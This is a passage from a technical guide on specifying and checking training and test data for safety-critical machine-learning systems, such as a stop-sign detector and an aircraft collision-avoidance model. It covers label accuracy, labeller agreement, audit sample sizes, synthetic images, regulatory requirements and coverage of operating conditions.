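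DR3 also sets no upper limit on the size of the box, so a box around the entire image would satisfy it. Even a limit of 10% larger than the smallest box that fits would be too loose if the system estimates distance from the width of the box, because a label 10% too wide would put a sign 80 metres away about 7 metres too close. To stay within SR3's 1.2 metres, the width would have to be correct to about 1.5%, or a quarter of a pixel for a sign that appears 16 pixels wide.

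No one can draw boxes that precisely by hand. The team would need to measure distances another way, such as with a laser, or ask the system engineers to reconsider SR3. Finding this out before anyone has labelled 50,000 images would save a lot of work.

### Rewriting a vague requirement

"Sufficiently representative", in DR1, combines two properties. Each image should look like one that the car's camera could have taken, which is relevance. The images as a group should show conditions in the proportions expected in operation, which is representativeness, and no single image can have that property. DR1 is easier to check if the team splits it in two and gives each part a property, a measure, a threshold, a dataset and a form of evidence. The values here are illustrative:

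| | DR1a | DR1b |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Relevance | Representativeness |
| Measure | Resolution, and height of the camera above the road | Share of images from night driving |
| Threshold | 1920 × 1080 pixels, and 1.2 to 1.5 metres | Within 2 percentage points of the share in driving logs |
| Dataset | All three | Verification data, apart from the deliberately difficult cases |
| Evidence | Camera records for every vehicle that collected images | Timestamps, and a comparison with the logs |

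A full version would need more rows, for example for the lens and exposure. The thresholds also need reasons, because without one, "1.2 to 1.5 metres" is precise but no better supported than "sufficiently representative". The team could justify the range of heights by filming the same signs from several heights and finding the point at which recall starts to fall.

### How SMIRK wrote its data requirements

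Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published a complete safety case for the learned component in SMIRK, a system that brakes for pedestrians in a simulator, in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). They deliberately chose a very small ODD: a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even so, they wrote 20 data requirements, mostly adapted from Gauerhof and colleagues (2020).

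| Property | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 7 | An image with pedestrians shows only one |
| Completeness | 7 | Pedestrians cross at all distances from 10 to 100 metres |
| Balance | 3 | The dataset has both positive and negative examples |
| Accuracy | 3 | Boxes are at most 10% larger than the smallest that fits |

In the completeness requirements, Borg and colleagues replaced the word "sufficient" with more specific wording. They also added a requirement to include pedestrians at every pace from standing still to running at 15 km/h. The simulated pedestrians who cross the road move at up to 4 metres per second (14.4 km/h). This shortfall hardly matters, but a reader can find it only because the requirement gives a number. Other requirements are still vague, such as the one for "different levels of occlusion".

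Two of the balance requirements require fairness with respect to gender and age, but the simulator's catalogue of characters has no girls and no female road workers, so Borg and colleagues could not add either. They also use this catalogue to define which pedestrians exist in the ODD, which makes completeness much easier to achieve than on a real road. They admit that they included the requirement for negative examples mainly to match the earlier work and to pre-empt questions from assessors.

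They also provide a matrix that links data requirements to model safety requirements. It links the 50-centimetre limit on position error to the range of distances and to all three accuracy requirements, which makes sense. But it lists another performance requirement as unrelated to the data. Under that requirement, in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the model may miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one image.

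Testing that requirement takes consecutive frames. SMIRK's team recorded 10 frames a second, so its data happen to be suitable, but another team could meet all 20 requirements and deliver only single photographs. A requirement for consecutive frames would prevent this.

### What standards and regulators require

The main standards and laws on data mostly require a process, and they leave developers to choose and justify the thresholds.

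According to Hawkins's summary, **ISO/PAS 8800** requires car developers to define a life cycle for their datasets, from collection to maintenance, and identify the relevant safety properties. They must analyse how defects in the data could violate AI safety requirements, and write dataset requirements that prevent or mitigate those defects. They must also be able to trace dataset requirements to AI safety requirements, so the specification requires both routes of derivation.

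Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the data for high-risk systems to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" (the phrase used in DR1) and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for their purpose. Developers must also look for biases and gaps. The EU has postponed these duties through its Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products.

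Article 10 does not apply directly to a stop-sign detector in a car or to an aircraft system, because the Act largely leaves both to their own safety legislation. When the EU makes new rules for AI safety components under that legislation, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account.

**Aviation.** EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has started this process with NPA 2025-07, a proposal containing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA published it on 10 November 2025, according to *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), a notice from the Czech aviation authority. The news site Unmanned Airspace reported a three-month consultation and plans for a second proposal in 2026, which would bring the framework into the rules for particular parts of aviation.

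*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes data objectives that EASA had already set out in a concept paper. Objective DA-04 requires applicants to write data quality requirements that cover completeness, representativeness and the origin of the data. Objective DM-08 requires them to confirm that the test data cover the whole ODD. For representativeness, EASA expects the data to follow the distribution prescribed for the input space. It suggests statistical tests but sets no numerical threshold.

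The aviation industry is also writing its own standard for learned components, called ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE, SAE's European counterpart. The draft went out for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). That month, SAE International (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026, while EUROCAE has listed 31 December 2026. Teams working from the draft should compare it with the final text once that is available.

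IEC PAS 63621:2026 covers data for AI in medical devices, including the data a device analyses in use. BSI describes a life cycle of six stages: requirements, planning, acquisition, development, provisioning and decommissioning. Manufacturers must define their own data quality model, based on recognised characteristics from other standards. Extra requirements apply to supervised, semi-supervised and reinforcement learning. Manufacturers must also keep checking data quality after release, because data that once met the requirements may stop meeting them as clinical practice and patient populations change.

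## Showing that data items are relevant and correctly labelled

A reviewer can judge relevance and accuracy one item at a time, for example by checking whether a photograph came from the right camera and has the right label, but has to consider the whole dataset to judge completeness and balance. Examining 50,000 images individually is impractical, so teams check the records attached to the images and a sample of the labels.

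Hawkins offers evidence that the data meets three requirements on relevance and labelling: images must resemble those from the car's own camera (DR1), they must include only signs found on UK roads (DR2), and boxes must contain the whole sign (DR3). The evidence seems reasonable but leaves important questions open.

### Checking where each image came from

The first evidence of relevance is a record of how each image came into the dataset.

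| Record | What to check | An image that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Who took the image, and whether anyone has edited it | A web photograph with no history |
| Sensor | Camera model, lens and exposure settings | A picture from a phone |
| Mounting | Height and angle of the camera | A view from the roof of a lorry |
| Format | Resolution and compression | A small image that someone has enlarged |
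| Place | Whether the road is within the ODD | A sign in a pedestrian precinct |
| Date | Whether the sign's design is still in use | A sign that the authorities have withdrawn |

Software can run most of these checks on the data stored with each file. If a record is missing, the team cannot show that the image is relevant, even if it looks normal. Each check also needs a tolerance, which is hardest to set for the camera.

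### What "comparable" cameras would have to mean

Hawkins's images come from a different camera than the car's. As evidence for DR1, Hawkins states that the two cameras have "comparable" performance characteristics and that their images have identical resolution, but gives no measurements.

Images with the same resolution can show the same object in different detail. A distant stop sign that is 16 pixels wide in an image taken through a 60-degree lens is only 9 pixels wide at the same resolution through a 90-degree lens.

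The evidence also omits the camera's mounting, although a footnote to DR1 includes it. Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, measured how mounting affects detection. They recorded the same scenes in a driving simulator from the camera positions of an SUV and of a small car, where the cameras were 50 centimetres lower and closer together. The cameras were otherwise the same. They trained six object detectors on one set of images and tested them on the other. Mean average precision (mAP) fell by 19.6 points on average, and by about 6 to 37 points depending on the detector. For detectors trained on the SUV's images and tested on the small car's, the average position error grew by 0.34 metres, more than a quarter of the error SR3 allows.

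These detectors combine six cameras to locate objects in three dimensions, so a sign detector with one camera might lose much less. But both sets of images would pass Hawkins's check, because the cameras and their resolution were identical.

Engineers can measure sharpness and noise directly, but it is hard to predict detection performance from those measurements. *Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI* (2026) tested detectors on images in which each pixel covered one or two metres of ground. Very low sharpness made detection worse, but moderate changes in sharpness did not produce proportional changes in accuracy. Exposure also affects image quality. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) describes a dataset that captures real shifts in quality by varying a camera's light sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. Images from two identical cameras may therefore not be comparable if their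 exposure settings differ.

A better definition of "comparable" is that the model performs almost equally well on images from both cameras. To test this, a team could mount both cameras on the intended vehicle, each in its own position, and drive past the same signs. Suppose the team decides in advance to accept a loss of up to 2 percentage points in recall. Of 600 signs, the model detects 12 only in the collecting camera's images and 6 only in the car camera's images. Recall is therefore 1 point lower with the car's camera, but the 95% upper limit on the loss is about 2.2 points, so the test has not shown that the cameras are comparable. If the proportions stayed the same, the team would need about 810 signs to bring that limit down to 2 points.

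The team should repeat the comparison at night and at long distances, where differences between cameras are likely to be largest. This takes much less work than collecting 52,000 new images.

### German roads and UK signs

The images also come from Germany. To satisfy DR2, Hawkins's team removed signs that do not apply in the UK. It is unclear whether they removed whole images or only the labels. If they removed only the labels, the foreign signs are still in the images, which violates DR2 as written and trains the model to treat those signs as background.

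Removing foreign signs also does not check the remaining signs. A German "50" sign looks much like a UK one, but it means 50 km/h (31 mph). The label must record the unit, or the software that uses the label must know which country the car is in.

The surroundings differ too. UK drivers keep left and see most signs on the left, whereas most German signs are on the right. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detectors that move between settings, calls this kind of difference contextual shift, where the same object appears at other scales or in other surroundings. Mirroring the German images would move most signs to the left, but it would also make the word "STOP" read backwards.

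More basically, the images may be useless for testing whether a detector finds a small sign in a busy street. Hawkins does not name the dataset, but the country and the 43 classes match the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) from 2011. *Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2025) explains that recognition datasets contain images already cropped to about the size of the sign. If GTSRB is the source, the images do not resemble full frames from a car's camera.

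German images could still be useful for training. The team could justify using them by testing the finished model on UK images from the car's own camera. German images are much harder to justify as verification data, because the team would have no UK results to compare them with.

### Writing rules for labellers

The evidence for DR3 is that labellers receive training, particularly on labelling partly hidden signs individually, and that someone checks a random sample of boxes. Training is useful, but it does not show that the rules were clear or that the labellers followed them.

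For the stop-sign detector, the rules would have to cover cases like these:

- a stop sign seen from behind
- a sign reflected in a shop window
- a sign that roadworkers have covered with a bag
- the "stop" sign held by a school crossing patrol.

Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) warn in *Revolt* that incomplete or ambiguous guidelines lead people to interpret the same concept differently. Screening out poor workers does not solve this problem and can cause honest work to be rejected.

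DR3 requires labellers to include the hidden part of a sign, which they have to guess, but it also needs to specify how much of the sign must be visible. *AutoVDC* (2025), which looked for wrong labels in the KITTI dataset of street scenes, counts labels on almost completely hidden objects as errors. A box around a sign that is 95% hidden could therefore be correct under DR3 but an error under AutoVDC's rule. Since MLR2 covers signs that are up to 50% hidden, the team could require a label whenever at least half of the sign is visible and mark less visible signs as "uncertain".

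Labels can also differ between datasets because the datasets follow different labelling rules. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* gives the tightness of bounding boxes as an example. If a team combines a dataset with boxes around the whole sign and one with boxes around only the visible part, the combination can break DR3 even if each dataset is correct by its own rules.

Abbaspour and colleagues note that dataset specifications often include attributes such as how much of an object is hidden and which lane it relates to. The sign detector's dataset needs both, because SR1 applies only to signs on the planned path and an auditor cannot select the partly hidden signs unless someone has recorded which ones they are.

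### How consistent labellers are

A person's idea of a category can change while they are labelling data. *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) calls this concept evolution. Nine machine-learning experts each labelled the same 200 web pages in two sessions, and their labels were 81% consistent between sessions. The change was statistically significant for six of the nine experts.

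Stop signs have a much clearer definition than most categories of web page, so their labels should be more consistent. But the result means that a team should measure consistency even when its labellers are experts. Kulesza and colleagues also found that people labelled more consistently with tools that helped them define and refine a concept as they worked, for example by grouping similar items.

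The usual check is double labelling, in which two people label the same items independently. Simple agreement between them can be misleading when the object is rare. Suppose two people each examine 1,000 image patches for stop signs:

| | Second labeller: sign | Second labeller: no sign |
|---|---|---|
| First labeller: sign | 10 | 10 |
| First labeller: no sign | 10 | 970 |

They agree on 98% of the patches, but on only 10 of the 30 that either of them marked as a sign. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

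κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each person marks 2% of the patches, so chance agreement is 0.02² + 0.98² = 0.961. This gives a kappa of (0.98 − 0.961) / (1 − 0.961), or about 0.49. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For boxes, the team can instead use the overlap between the two people's boxes (IoU).

The same table gives a rough estimate of how many signs both people missed. If all the marks are correct and the two people miss signs independently, the total number of signs is about 20 × 20 / 10 = 40. They found 30 between them, so they both missed about 10. The true number missed is probably higher, because a sign that is hard for one person to see is usually hard for the other.

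A team can sensibly hide the first person's answers from the second when checking labels, but show them when searching for objects that nobody has labelled. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, found that people tend to accept a suggested class when they are unsure. For kitchen objects in a collection of everyday photographs, suggesting a class raised the probability that people chose it by 16.8 percentage points. To find missing objects, however, the researchers showed each person the existing marks and asked for any that were missing. A team that does the same would still need some independent searches to estimate how many objects both people missed.

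### How large an audit must be

Hawkins does not specify how many boxes the team samples for DR3, or how many errors it would accept. By the zero-error bound, 300 correct labels in a random sample support an error rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. This applies to all the labels together, and supports much weaker claims about rare kinds of sign. The shares here are illustrative:

| Signs | Share of labels | Expected number in a sample of 300 | Upper limit on error rate if all are correct |
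|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 300 | 1% |
| At night | 15% | 45 | 6% |
| Partly hidden | 2% | 6 | 39% |

The weakest limit is for partly hidden signs, which are the ones DR3 is about, since it is easy to draw a box around a fully visible sign.

To get 300 partly hidden signs by random sampling, the team would have to check about 15,000 labels. It could check far fewer by stratifying the audit, which means dividing the labels into groups and sampling each one separately. The groups should be based on the hazards. For example, the team could check 300 partly hidden stop signs and 300 distant ones, but only 50 signs that warn of wildlife. To estimate the overall error rate, it would then have to weight each group's error rate by the group's share of the dataset.

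An audit of boxes also cannot find a sign that has no box, so auditors have to sample whole images and search them for unlabelled signs. They can select these images by weather, time of day and location, but not by the "partly hidden" attribute, because an unlabelled sign has no attributes. If the team has a map of stop signs along the route, it can check that each sign has a label in the images taken nearby.

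If auditors notice only two out of three labelling errors, finding none in 300 labels supports an upper limit of about 1.5% on the error rate, rather than 1%. The team can estimate how many errors auditors miss by inserting some wrong labels and counting how many the auditors find.

### Label errors in driving datasets

Recent studies suggest that missing labels are often the main problem. Penquitt and colleagues relabelled four public datasets, including two street-scene datasets, KITTI and Cityscapes. Experts then searched a sample of images for objects missing from the old and new labels. The last three rows show errors as a percentage of the original labels, counting only clear cases at least 40 pixels high.

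| | KITTI | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| Objects missing from the original labels | 41.5% | 11.1% |
| Objects still missing after relabelling | 11.6% | 3.8% |
| Clear objects with no label | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| Clear objects with a badly placed box | 5.5% | 2.1% |
| Clear objects with the wrong class | 1.2% | 0.1% |

The 41.5% figure overstates the mistakes in KITTI because the experts counted objects in areas that its creators had deliberately marked as "don't care". The low figures for clear objects are not very reassuring for sign detection, though, since a stop sign 80 metres away is much smaller than those objects.

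Two smaller studies also found many errors in KITTI. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) corrected 97 images by hand, adding 430 boxes to the original 566 and removing 41. Nearly all the added boxes marked cars, mostly heavily hidden, far away or cut off by the edge of the image. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), an earlier study that shares some authors with Penquitt's, found that at least 18% of pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate.

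The effect on test scores can be large and can go in either direction. When Penquitt and colleagues replaced the original labels with the new ones, the mAP of one detector, YOLOv8-L, fell from 74.7% to 26.7% on KITTI but rose from 38.1% to 44.4% on Cityscapes. They conclude that the ranking of detectors stays largely stable, but on KITTI a general-purpose detector, Grounding DINO, moved from fourth place out of six to first. The detectors trained on KITTI had probably learned to ignore the objects that its labellers ignored.

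Missing labels could easily hide a failure of SR1. Suppose the test images contain 1,000 stop signs, but the labellers missed 50 that were hard to see. If the detector finds 912 of the 950 labelled signs, its measured recall is 96%, which passes. But if it finds only 10 of the 50 unlabelled signs, its true recall is 92.2%, which fails. The test would also count those 10 correct detections as false positives.

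Software can help find label errors by listing the places where a detector's output differs from the labels. The best method in Penquitt's comparison sorted these differences by the detector's confidence. At its best setting, it found 62% of the errors in KITTI and 44% of those in Cityscapes, though its list for Cityscapes was mostly false alarms. This approach can't find an error that the detector shares with the labellers, such as a sign that both missed. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* also warns that relabelling with poor-quality annotations may introduce more errors than it fixes.

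These studies cover street scenes and everyday photographs, and mostly concern objects other than road signs. Their error rates should not be applied to X-rays or aircraft images, because the labellers and the difficulty of the task are different.

### Whether synthetic images are relevant and accurate

Teams sometimes add synthetic images to fill gaps in a dataset. Hawkins uses mathematical models to add fog to real images and generative AI to add glare and rain. People then check a random sample of the AI-generated images for relevance and accuracy, and can spot obvious faults such as rain that has distorted the lettering on a sign. But an image that looks realistic to a person may still affect the model differently from a real one.

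One way to measure realism is to train a model on synthetic images and test it on real ones, and then do the reverse. Sielemann and colleagues did this with computer-generated German traffic signs, using the 43 classes that also appear in GTSRB:

| Training images | Accuracy on real signs (GTSRB) | Accuracy on synthetic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 99.9% | 89.4% |
| Synthetic | 98.3% | 99.5% |

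Training on the synthetic images lowers accuracy on real signs by only 1.6 points, but this raises the error rate from 0.1% to 1.7%, or 17 times as many errors. The gap is much larger when the synthetic images are used for testing. A model that gets 0.1% of real signs wrong gets 10.6% of the synthetic ones wrong. The synthetic signs may be harder, with more dirt and blur, but either way the error rate on them does not predict the error rate on real roads. Sielemann and colleagues say that the requirements for test data are considerably higher than for training data.

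Their images also leave out retroreflection, which makes road signs shine in a car's headlights. This makes it difficult to argue that the night images are relevant to a car that drives in the dark.

A team can test artificial fog more directly by photographing the same 200 signs in clear weather and in real fog, then adding artificial fog to the clear images. Suppose the detector misses 20 signs in each foggy set, but only four signs are missed in both, where two would be expected by chance. The miss rates match, but the artificial fog is mostly causing different failures from the real fog. The team should also repeat the real-fog photographs to see how much the misses vary between two sets of real images.

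Synthetic images can be labelled more accurately because the simulator sets the exact position of each sign. It can provide boxes precise enough for SR3, which no one can draw by hand. Images altered after labelling need more care because they keep the original's label. If artificial fog completely hides a stop sign, the box is still in the right place, but the detector is now expected to find something that nobody could see.

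## Showing that a dataset is complete

A dataset can be incomplete even if every image comes from the right camera and has the right label, for example because none of the images shows fog at night. Engineers can check for such gaps only if they have a list of what the dataset should contain.

### Why completeness needs a list

A condition cell is one combination of values of the listed conditions, such as heavy rain with fog in the dark. A dataset is complete relative to the list if every cell that can occur in operation contains a minimum number of items. If some cells fall short, the team can report the share that do not:

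coverage = cells with enough items / cells that can occur

*SCOUT* (2025), a framework for assessing driving data, describes coverage as the degree to which a dataset includes "all of the possible environmental conditions, behaviors, and hazards" in the ODD. Calculating coverage requires first deciding which differences between images count. Listing every difference, down to the shape of a cloud, would put each image in its own cell, while listing none would leave a single cell that one image could fill.

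Coverage depends on which conditions the team lists, so it can change when the data do not. Suppose a dataset has images of signs for all six combinations of three types of weather with day and night, so its coverage is 100%. If the team adds distance to the list, as "near" or "far", and all the signs in the images are near, coverage drops to 50%.

### From the ODD to a count

The usual procedure has six steps:

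1. List the attributes of the ODD.
2. Keep those that affect the model, and record the rest as irrelevant.
3. Divide each attribute into ranges.
4. Exclude combinations that cannot occur, with a reason for each exclusion.
5. Count the items in each remaining cell.
6. Compare the counts with a minimum.

The list should also include the type of object. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021) defines a situation as a type of object, such as a specific road sign, together with ranges of the operating conditions. A stop sign in fog and a speed limit sign in fog are therefore different situations.

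The ranges need physical limits. "High fog" could mean visibility below 80 metres, the distance in SR1, the requirement on missed signs. If it meant visibility below 200 metres, one image taken in 190-metre visibility would fill the cell but show little about dense fog. Salay and Czarnecki say the aim is to divide the inputs into parts within which the software should behave similarly.

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, apply a similar procedure to VerticalCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They divide its five inputs into ranges:

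| Input | Ranges | Ranges after simplification |
|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | 32 | 1 |
| Seconds to closest approach | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | 9 | 1 |
| **Cells** | **55,296,000** | **192,000** |

They then exclude encounters they consider unable to become dangerous. The aircraft can close the vertical gap at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, and a near collision means coming within 100 feet. With τ seconds left, an encounter can therefore become dangerous only if the gap is at most 100 + 3,200τ/60 feet, or about 633 feet at 10 seconds. They also exclude aircraft that are moving apart vertically. This leaves 76,416 cells.

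Their data, 1.97 million rows from earlier simulations, cover only 2,001 of those cells, or 2.6%. Coverage was higher before the exclusions, at 3.4%, because they removed more than two-thirds of the cells with data. The simulations were not designed for coverage, and Stefani and colleagues consider the exercise useful mainly for its list of empty cells, which engineers can turn into new scenarios.

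The exclusions need as much scrutiny as the count. Stefani and colleagues intend to remove a cell only if it is provably impossible or not critical. The altitude limit nearly meets that standard, but it assumes the other aircraft flies level. If both aircraft can climb or descend at full speed, the limit at 10 seconds is 1,167 feet.

The earlier cut, from 55 million cells to 192,000, is less well justified. The ODD allows the other aircraft to climb and descend, but the simulations kept it level, so the team used a single range for its vertical speed. Even 100% coverage of the remaining cells would provide no evidence about encounters with a climbing aircraft.

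Stefani and colleagues count a cell as covered once it contains one data point. They acknowledge that this shows only that someone has tested the model in that cell, not that the model behaves correctly there. Supporting a performance claim for each cell would take far more data.

### Counting the cells in DR5

DR5, Hawkins's completeness requirement for the sign detector, requires samples of each viable combination of the six features in MLR2. Rain, fog and glare each have four values, while ambient light, obscuration and damage each have three, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations in total. Hawkins says the features should be present for all classes of sign, and 43 classes bring the total to 74,304.

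The dataset has about 52,000 images. Even if no two images shared a cell, they would fill only 70% of the cells, so the team can't have an image in every cell without excluding some cells or adding synthetic images. The team sets aside 20% of the images for internal testing. The remaining 41,600 could fill at most 56% of the cells, and the 10,400 test images at most 14%.

Real images are also spread very unevenly across conditions. Suppose heavy fog appears in 1% of images, darkness in 20% and a half-hidden sign in 5%. If these conditions are independent, about five of the 52,000 images show all three, across all 43 classes. Yet Hawkins's team added a similar combination to the verification data after talking to experts.

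#### What exclusions can change

The word "viable" allows the team to exclude some cells, but Hawkins does not say which. A team might reason that the sun cannot cause glare in the dark, and that heavy rain and heavy fog rule out both glare and bright light. The effect on the count is large:

| Exclusions | Cells per class | Cells for 43 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,728 | 74,304 |
| No glare in the dark, and no glare or bright light in heavy rain or heavy fog | 855 | 36,765 |
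| The same, but with glare in the dark allowed | 1,287 | 55,341 |

With both exclusions, 52,000 images could in principle fill every cell. But oncoming headlights also cause glare in the dark, especially in rain, so excluding those cells is a mistake, though a plausible one. Once the team puts them back, there are again more cells than images, and the dataset cannot be complete.

#### What synthetic images can hide

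Hawkins's team found too few images with high levels of rain and filled the gap with synthetic ones. In principle, synthetic images make full coverage easy. A team could photograph stop signs in all 27 combinations of light, obscuration and damage, then make a version of each photograph for each of the 64 combinations of rain, fog and glare, filling all 1,728 cells.

The dataset would then be complete by the count, but it would contain only 27 real views of stop signs. The minimum should therefore apply to different signs in different places, and the team should report real and synthetic images separately. For stop signs, the evidence for DR5 might look like this (the split between the last three rows is invented):

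| Cells for stop signs | Number |
|---|---|
| All combinations | 1,728 |
| Excluded, each with a written reason | 441 |
| Filled with real images from at least three sites | 310 |
| Filled only with the help of synthetic images | 900 |
| Empty | 77 |

An assessor could then ask about the 77 empty cells and the 900 that depend on the quality of artificial weather. The team has to produce this table last, because balancing the classes can change the counts. Hawkins's team discarded surplus images of speed restriction signs, for example, and any of those could have been the only image in its cell.

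### Why separate counts for each feature are not enough

Hawkins's evidence for DR5 is a table of how the images are distributed by feature. It has columns for levels of rain, fog and glare, but none for light, obscuration or damage, and it has dashes instead of counts. Even with all the counts, a table like this could not show that the dataset covers combinations of features.

Here are two datasets of 100 images each:

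| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, day | 25 | 50 |
| Dry, night | 25 | 0 |
| Rain, day | 25 | 0 |
| Rain, night | 25 | 50 |

Both datasets have 50 dry images and 50 rainy ones, with 50 taken during the day and 50 at night. A feature-by-feature table would be identical for the two, although dataset B has no images for half of the combinations of weather and time of day.

Separate counts of two conditions guarantee that they occur together only if their shares add up to more than 100%, which the shares of dangerous conditions rarely do. For example, if 60% of images show rain and 70% were taken at night, at least 30% must show both.

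In Hawkins's example, the six features have 21 values between them. Four well-chosen images of a stop sign can include all 21 values but cover only four of the 1,728 possible combinations. Synthetic images can make counts of individual values even more misleading. If the team adds artificial heavy rain only to daytime images, the total for heavy rain will look sufficient even though the dataset still has no images of heavy rain at night.

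### Covering pairs and larger combinations

Software testers use t-way coverage as a compromise between checking each value alone and requiring every full combination of values. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines it as the share of valid combinations of t feature values that appear in the data. For t = 2, the team checks whether each valid pair, such as heavy fog and darkness, appears in the data, whatever the other features are.

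A single image covers 15 pairs at once, because six features form 15 pairs. This is why the method saves so much. For one class of sign, before any exclusions:

| Level | Combinations to cover | Fewest images that could cover them | A failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | 21 | 4 | Heavy fog in the dark |
| Pairs | 183 | At least 16 | Heavy fog in the dark with half the sign hidden |
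| Triples | 847 | 64 | The same, with severe damage to the sign |
| All six features | 1,728 | 1,728 | Anything that depends on an unlisted condition |

Pairwise coverage of all 43 classes might thus take as few as about 700 carefully chosen images, compared with 74,304 to cover every cell. But it can miss combinations of three conditions that are dangerous even though any two of the conditions together are harmless. For example, a dataset could include a fully visible sign in heavy fog at night, a half-hidden sign in heavy fog by day and a half-hidden sign on a clear night. All three pairs would count as covered, but no image would show a half-hidden sign in heavy fog at night.

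Stefani and colleagues note in their August 2026 study of collision avoidance that EASA anticipates pairwise coverage in its objective LM-16. For the sign detector, the team might sensibly cover all pairs of conditions, then all triples that involve fog, darkness or obscuration, and finally any larger combinations that experts consider dangerous. The team would have to justify stopping there, perhaps with tests that show no sign of failures from four conditions acting together.

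A related measure, set difference coverage, compares two datasets with each other instead of with a full list of possible combinations. It is the share of combinations in one dataset that are missing from the other. If the test images contain 150 different pairs and 15 of those never appear in the training images, the value is 10%. If the model fails on those 15 pairs, adding training images that contain them may be enough to fix the failures.

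*Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites an earlier finding that datasets with greater combinatorial coverage lead to better models. However, larger datasets usually cover more combinations, so a convincing comparison has to use datasets of the same size. Better average performance also does not show that the model works in any particular cell.

### Partial domains and situation coverage

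Engineers can also organise the list by partial operational domain, which is a part of the ODD. Shahbeigi and colleagues attach the requirements for their lane-keeping car to these domains and represent each domain as a tree of attributes, such as scenery, weather and moving objects. If engineers later discover another attribute that affects the model, they have to update both the domains and the requirements.

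Building the ODD one domain at a time gives a team a manageable order of work, but merging domains can bring back the problem with separate counts. In an example from Shahbeigi and colleagues, merging a sunny domain with a rainy one produces a tree with both sun and rain under "weather". That is safe if the two domains differ only in their weather. If one was a sunny town and the other a rainy motorway, the merged tree would list two types of weather and two types of road, as if someone had also examined rainy towns. The team should keep the original domains on record and count coverage from those.

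In *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025), the York group explored how to list such conditions for a camera. Situation coverage measures how many of the relevant external circumstances a set of tests includes, whereas code coverage measures how much of the program has run. The group uses situation coverage to write robustness requirements instead of tests.

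They start from an existing catalogue of thirty factors that degrade a camera's images. They drop factors that affect only the frame rate or cause lost frames, and their final table has 22 factors in five groups. Each factor has two or three states. A lens scratch, for example, can be insignificant, tolerable for the model or bad enough to impair detection. They then list the combinations of states within each group:

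| Group | Example | Situations |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between individual cameras | Misaligned lens | 72 |
| Change over time | Ageing electronics | 36 |
| Usage | Scratched lens | 108 |
| Environment | Low light | 12 |
| Interaction with the rest of the car | Distortion from the windscreen | 24 |

Each of the 252 situations becomes the context for a requirement, such as detecting pedestrians near a crossing from 50 metres away. Combining the groups would produce about 81 million situations. Keeping the groups separate makes the list usable, but it leaves out failures that occur only when conditions from two groups coincide. For example, a scratch might matter mainly at night, when it scatters light from oncoming headlights, but no situation on the list combines a scratch with night-time.

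The group also uses dependencies between factors to remove impossible combinations, but these have little effect. Four of the five totals equal the product of the numbers of states. The fifth, for the usage group, is published as 108, while the product is 144. The published figure is consistent with applying only one of the usage group's three dependencies, that a vehicle impact always displaces the camera. Applying all three in the same way would leave 70 situations.

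In this case, applying fewer dependencies is probably safer. One of the other two dependencies is that lens scratches and obstructions often occur together. This suggests that images of a scratched but unobstructed lens will be rare, but such a lens is still possible. Engineers should exclude a combination only if it cannot happen.

Shahbeigi and colleagues call this a position paper, and its expert judgements are illustrative. They did not test a model or check a dataset, so they show how to build a list but not whether it predicts failures. The catalogue leaves out irregular effects, such as reflections that make an object appear twice. They plan to work on choosing the most critical situations, which a real project would need to do.

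Situations also don't describe change over time. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) distinguishes a situation, which is a configuration at one moment, from a scenario, which develops over several scenes. For example, a stop sign that disappears behind a lorry for two seconds is a scenario. A dataset could contain visible and hidden signs in every kind of weather but no recording of that sequence.

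### Measuring coverage inside the network

Lists of conditions depend on human judgement. An alternative is to use the model's responses to decide which inputs count as different. One such measure, neuron coverage, is the share of a network's units that at least one test image activates above some threshold. Salay and Czarnecki mention it as a counterpart to code coverage, but they give no evidence that it finds failures. It may miss failures because a unit can be active in many images, including some that the model gets wrong.

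A team can also measure coverage in an embedding space. A network converts each image into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and images that the network treats as similar get similar numbers. The team can then look for regions with few training images.

Geometric measures of coverage can be misleading, as Stefani and colleagues explain in their review of work by Hirschle and others. They are easiest to understand with a single dimension, such as distances from 0 to 80 metres:

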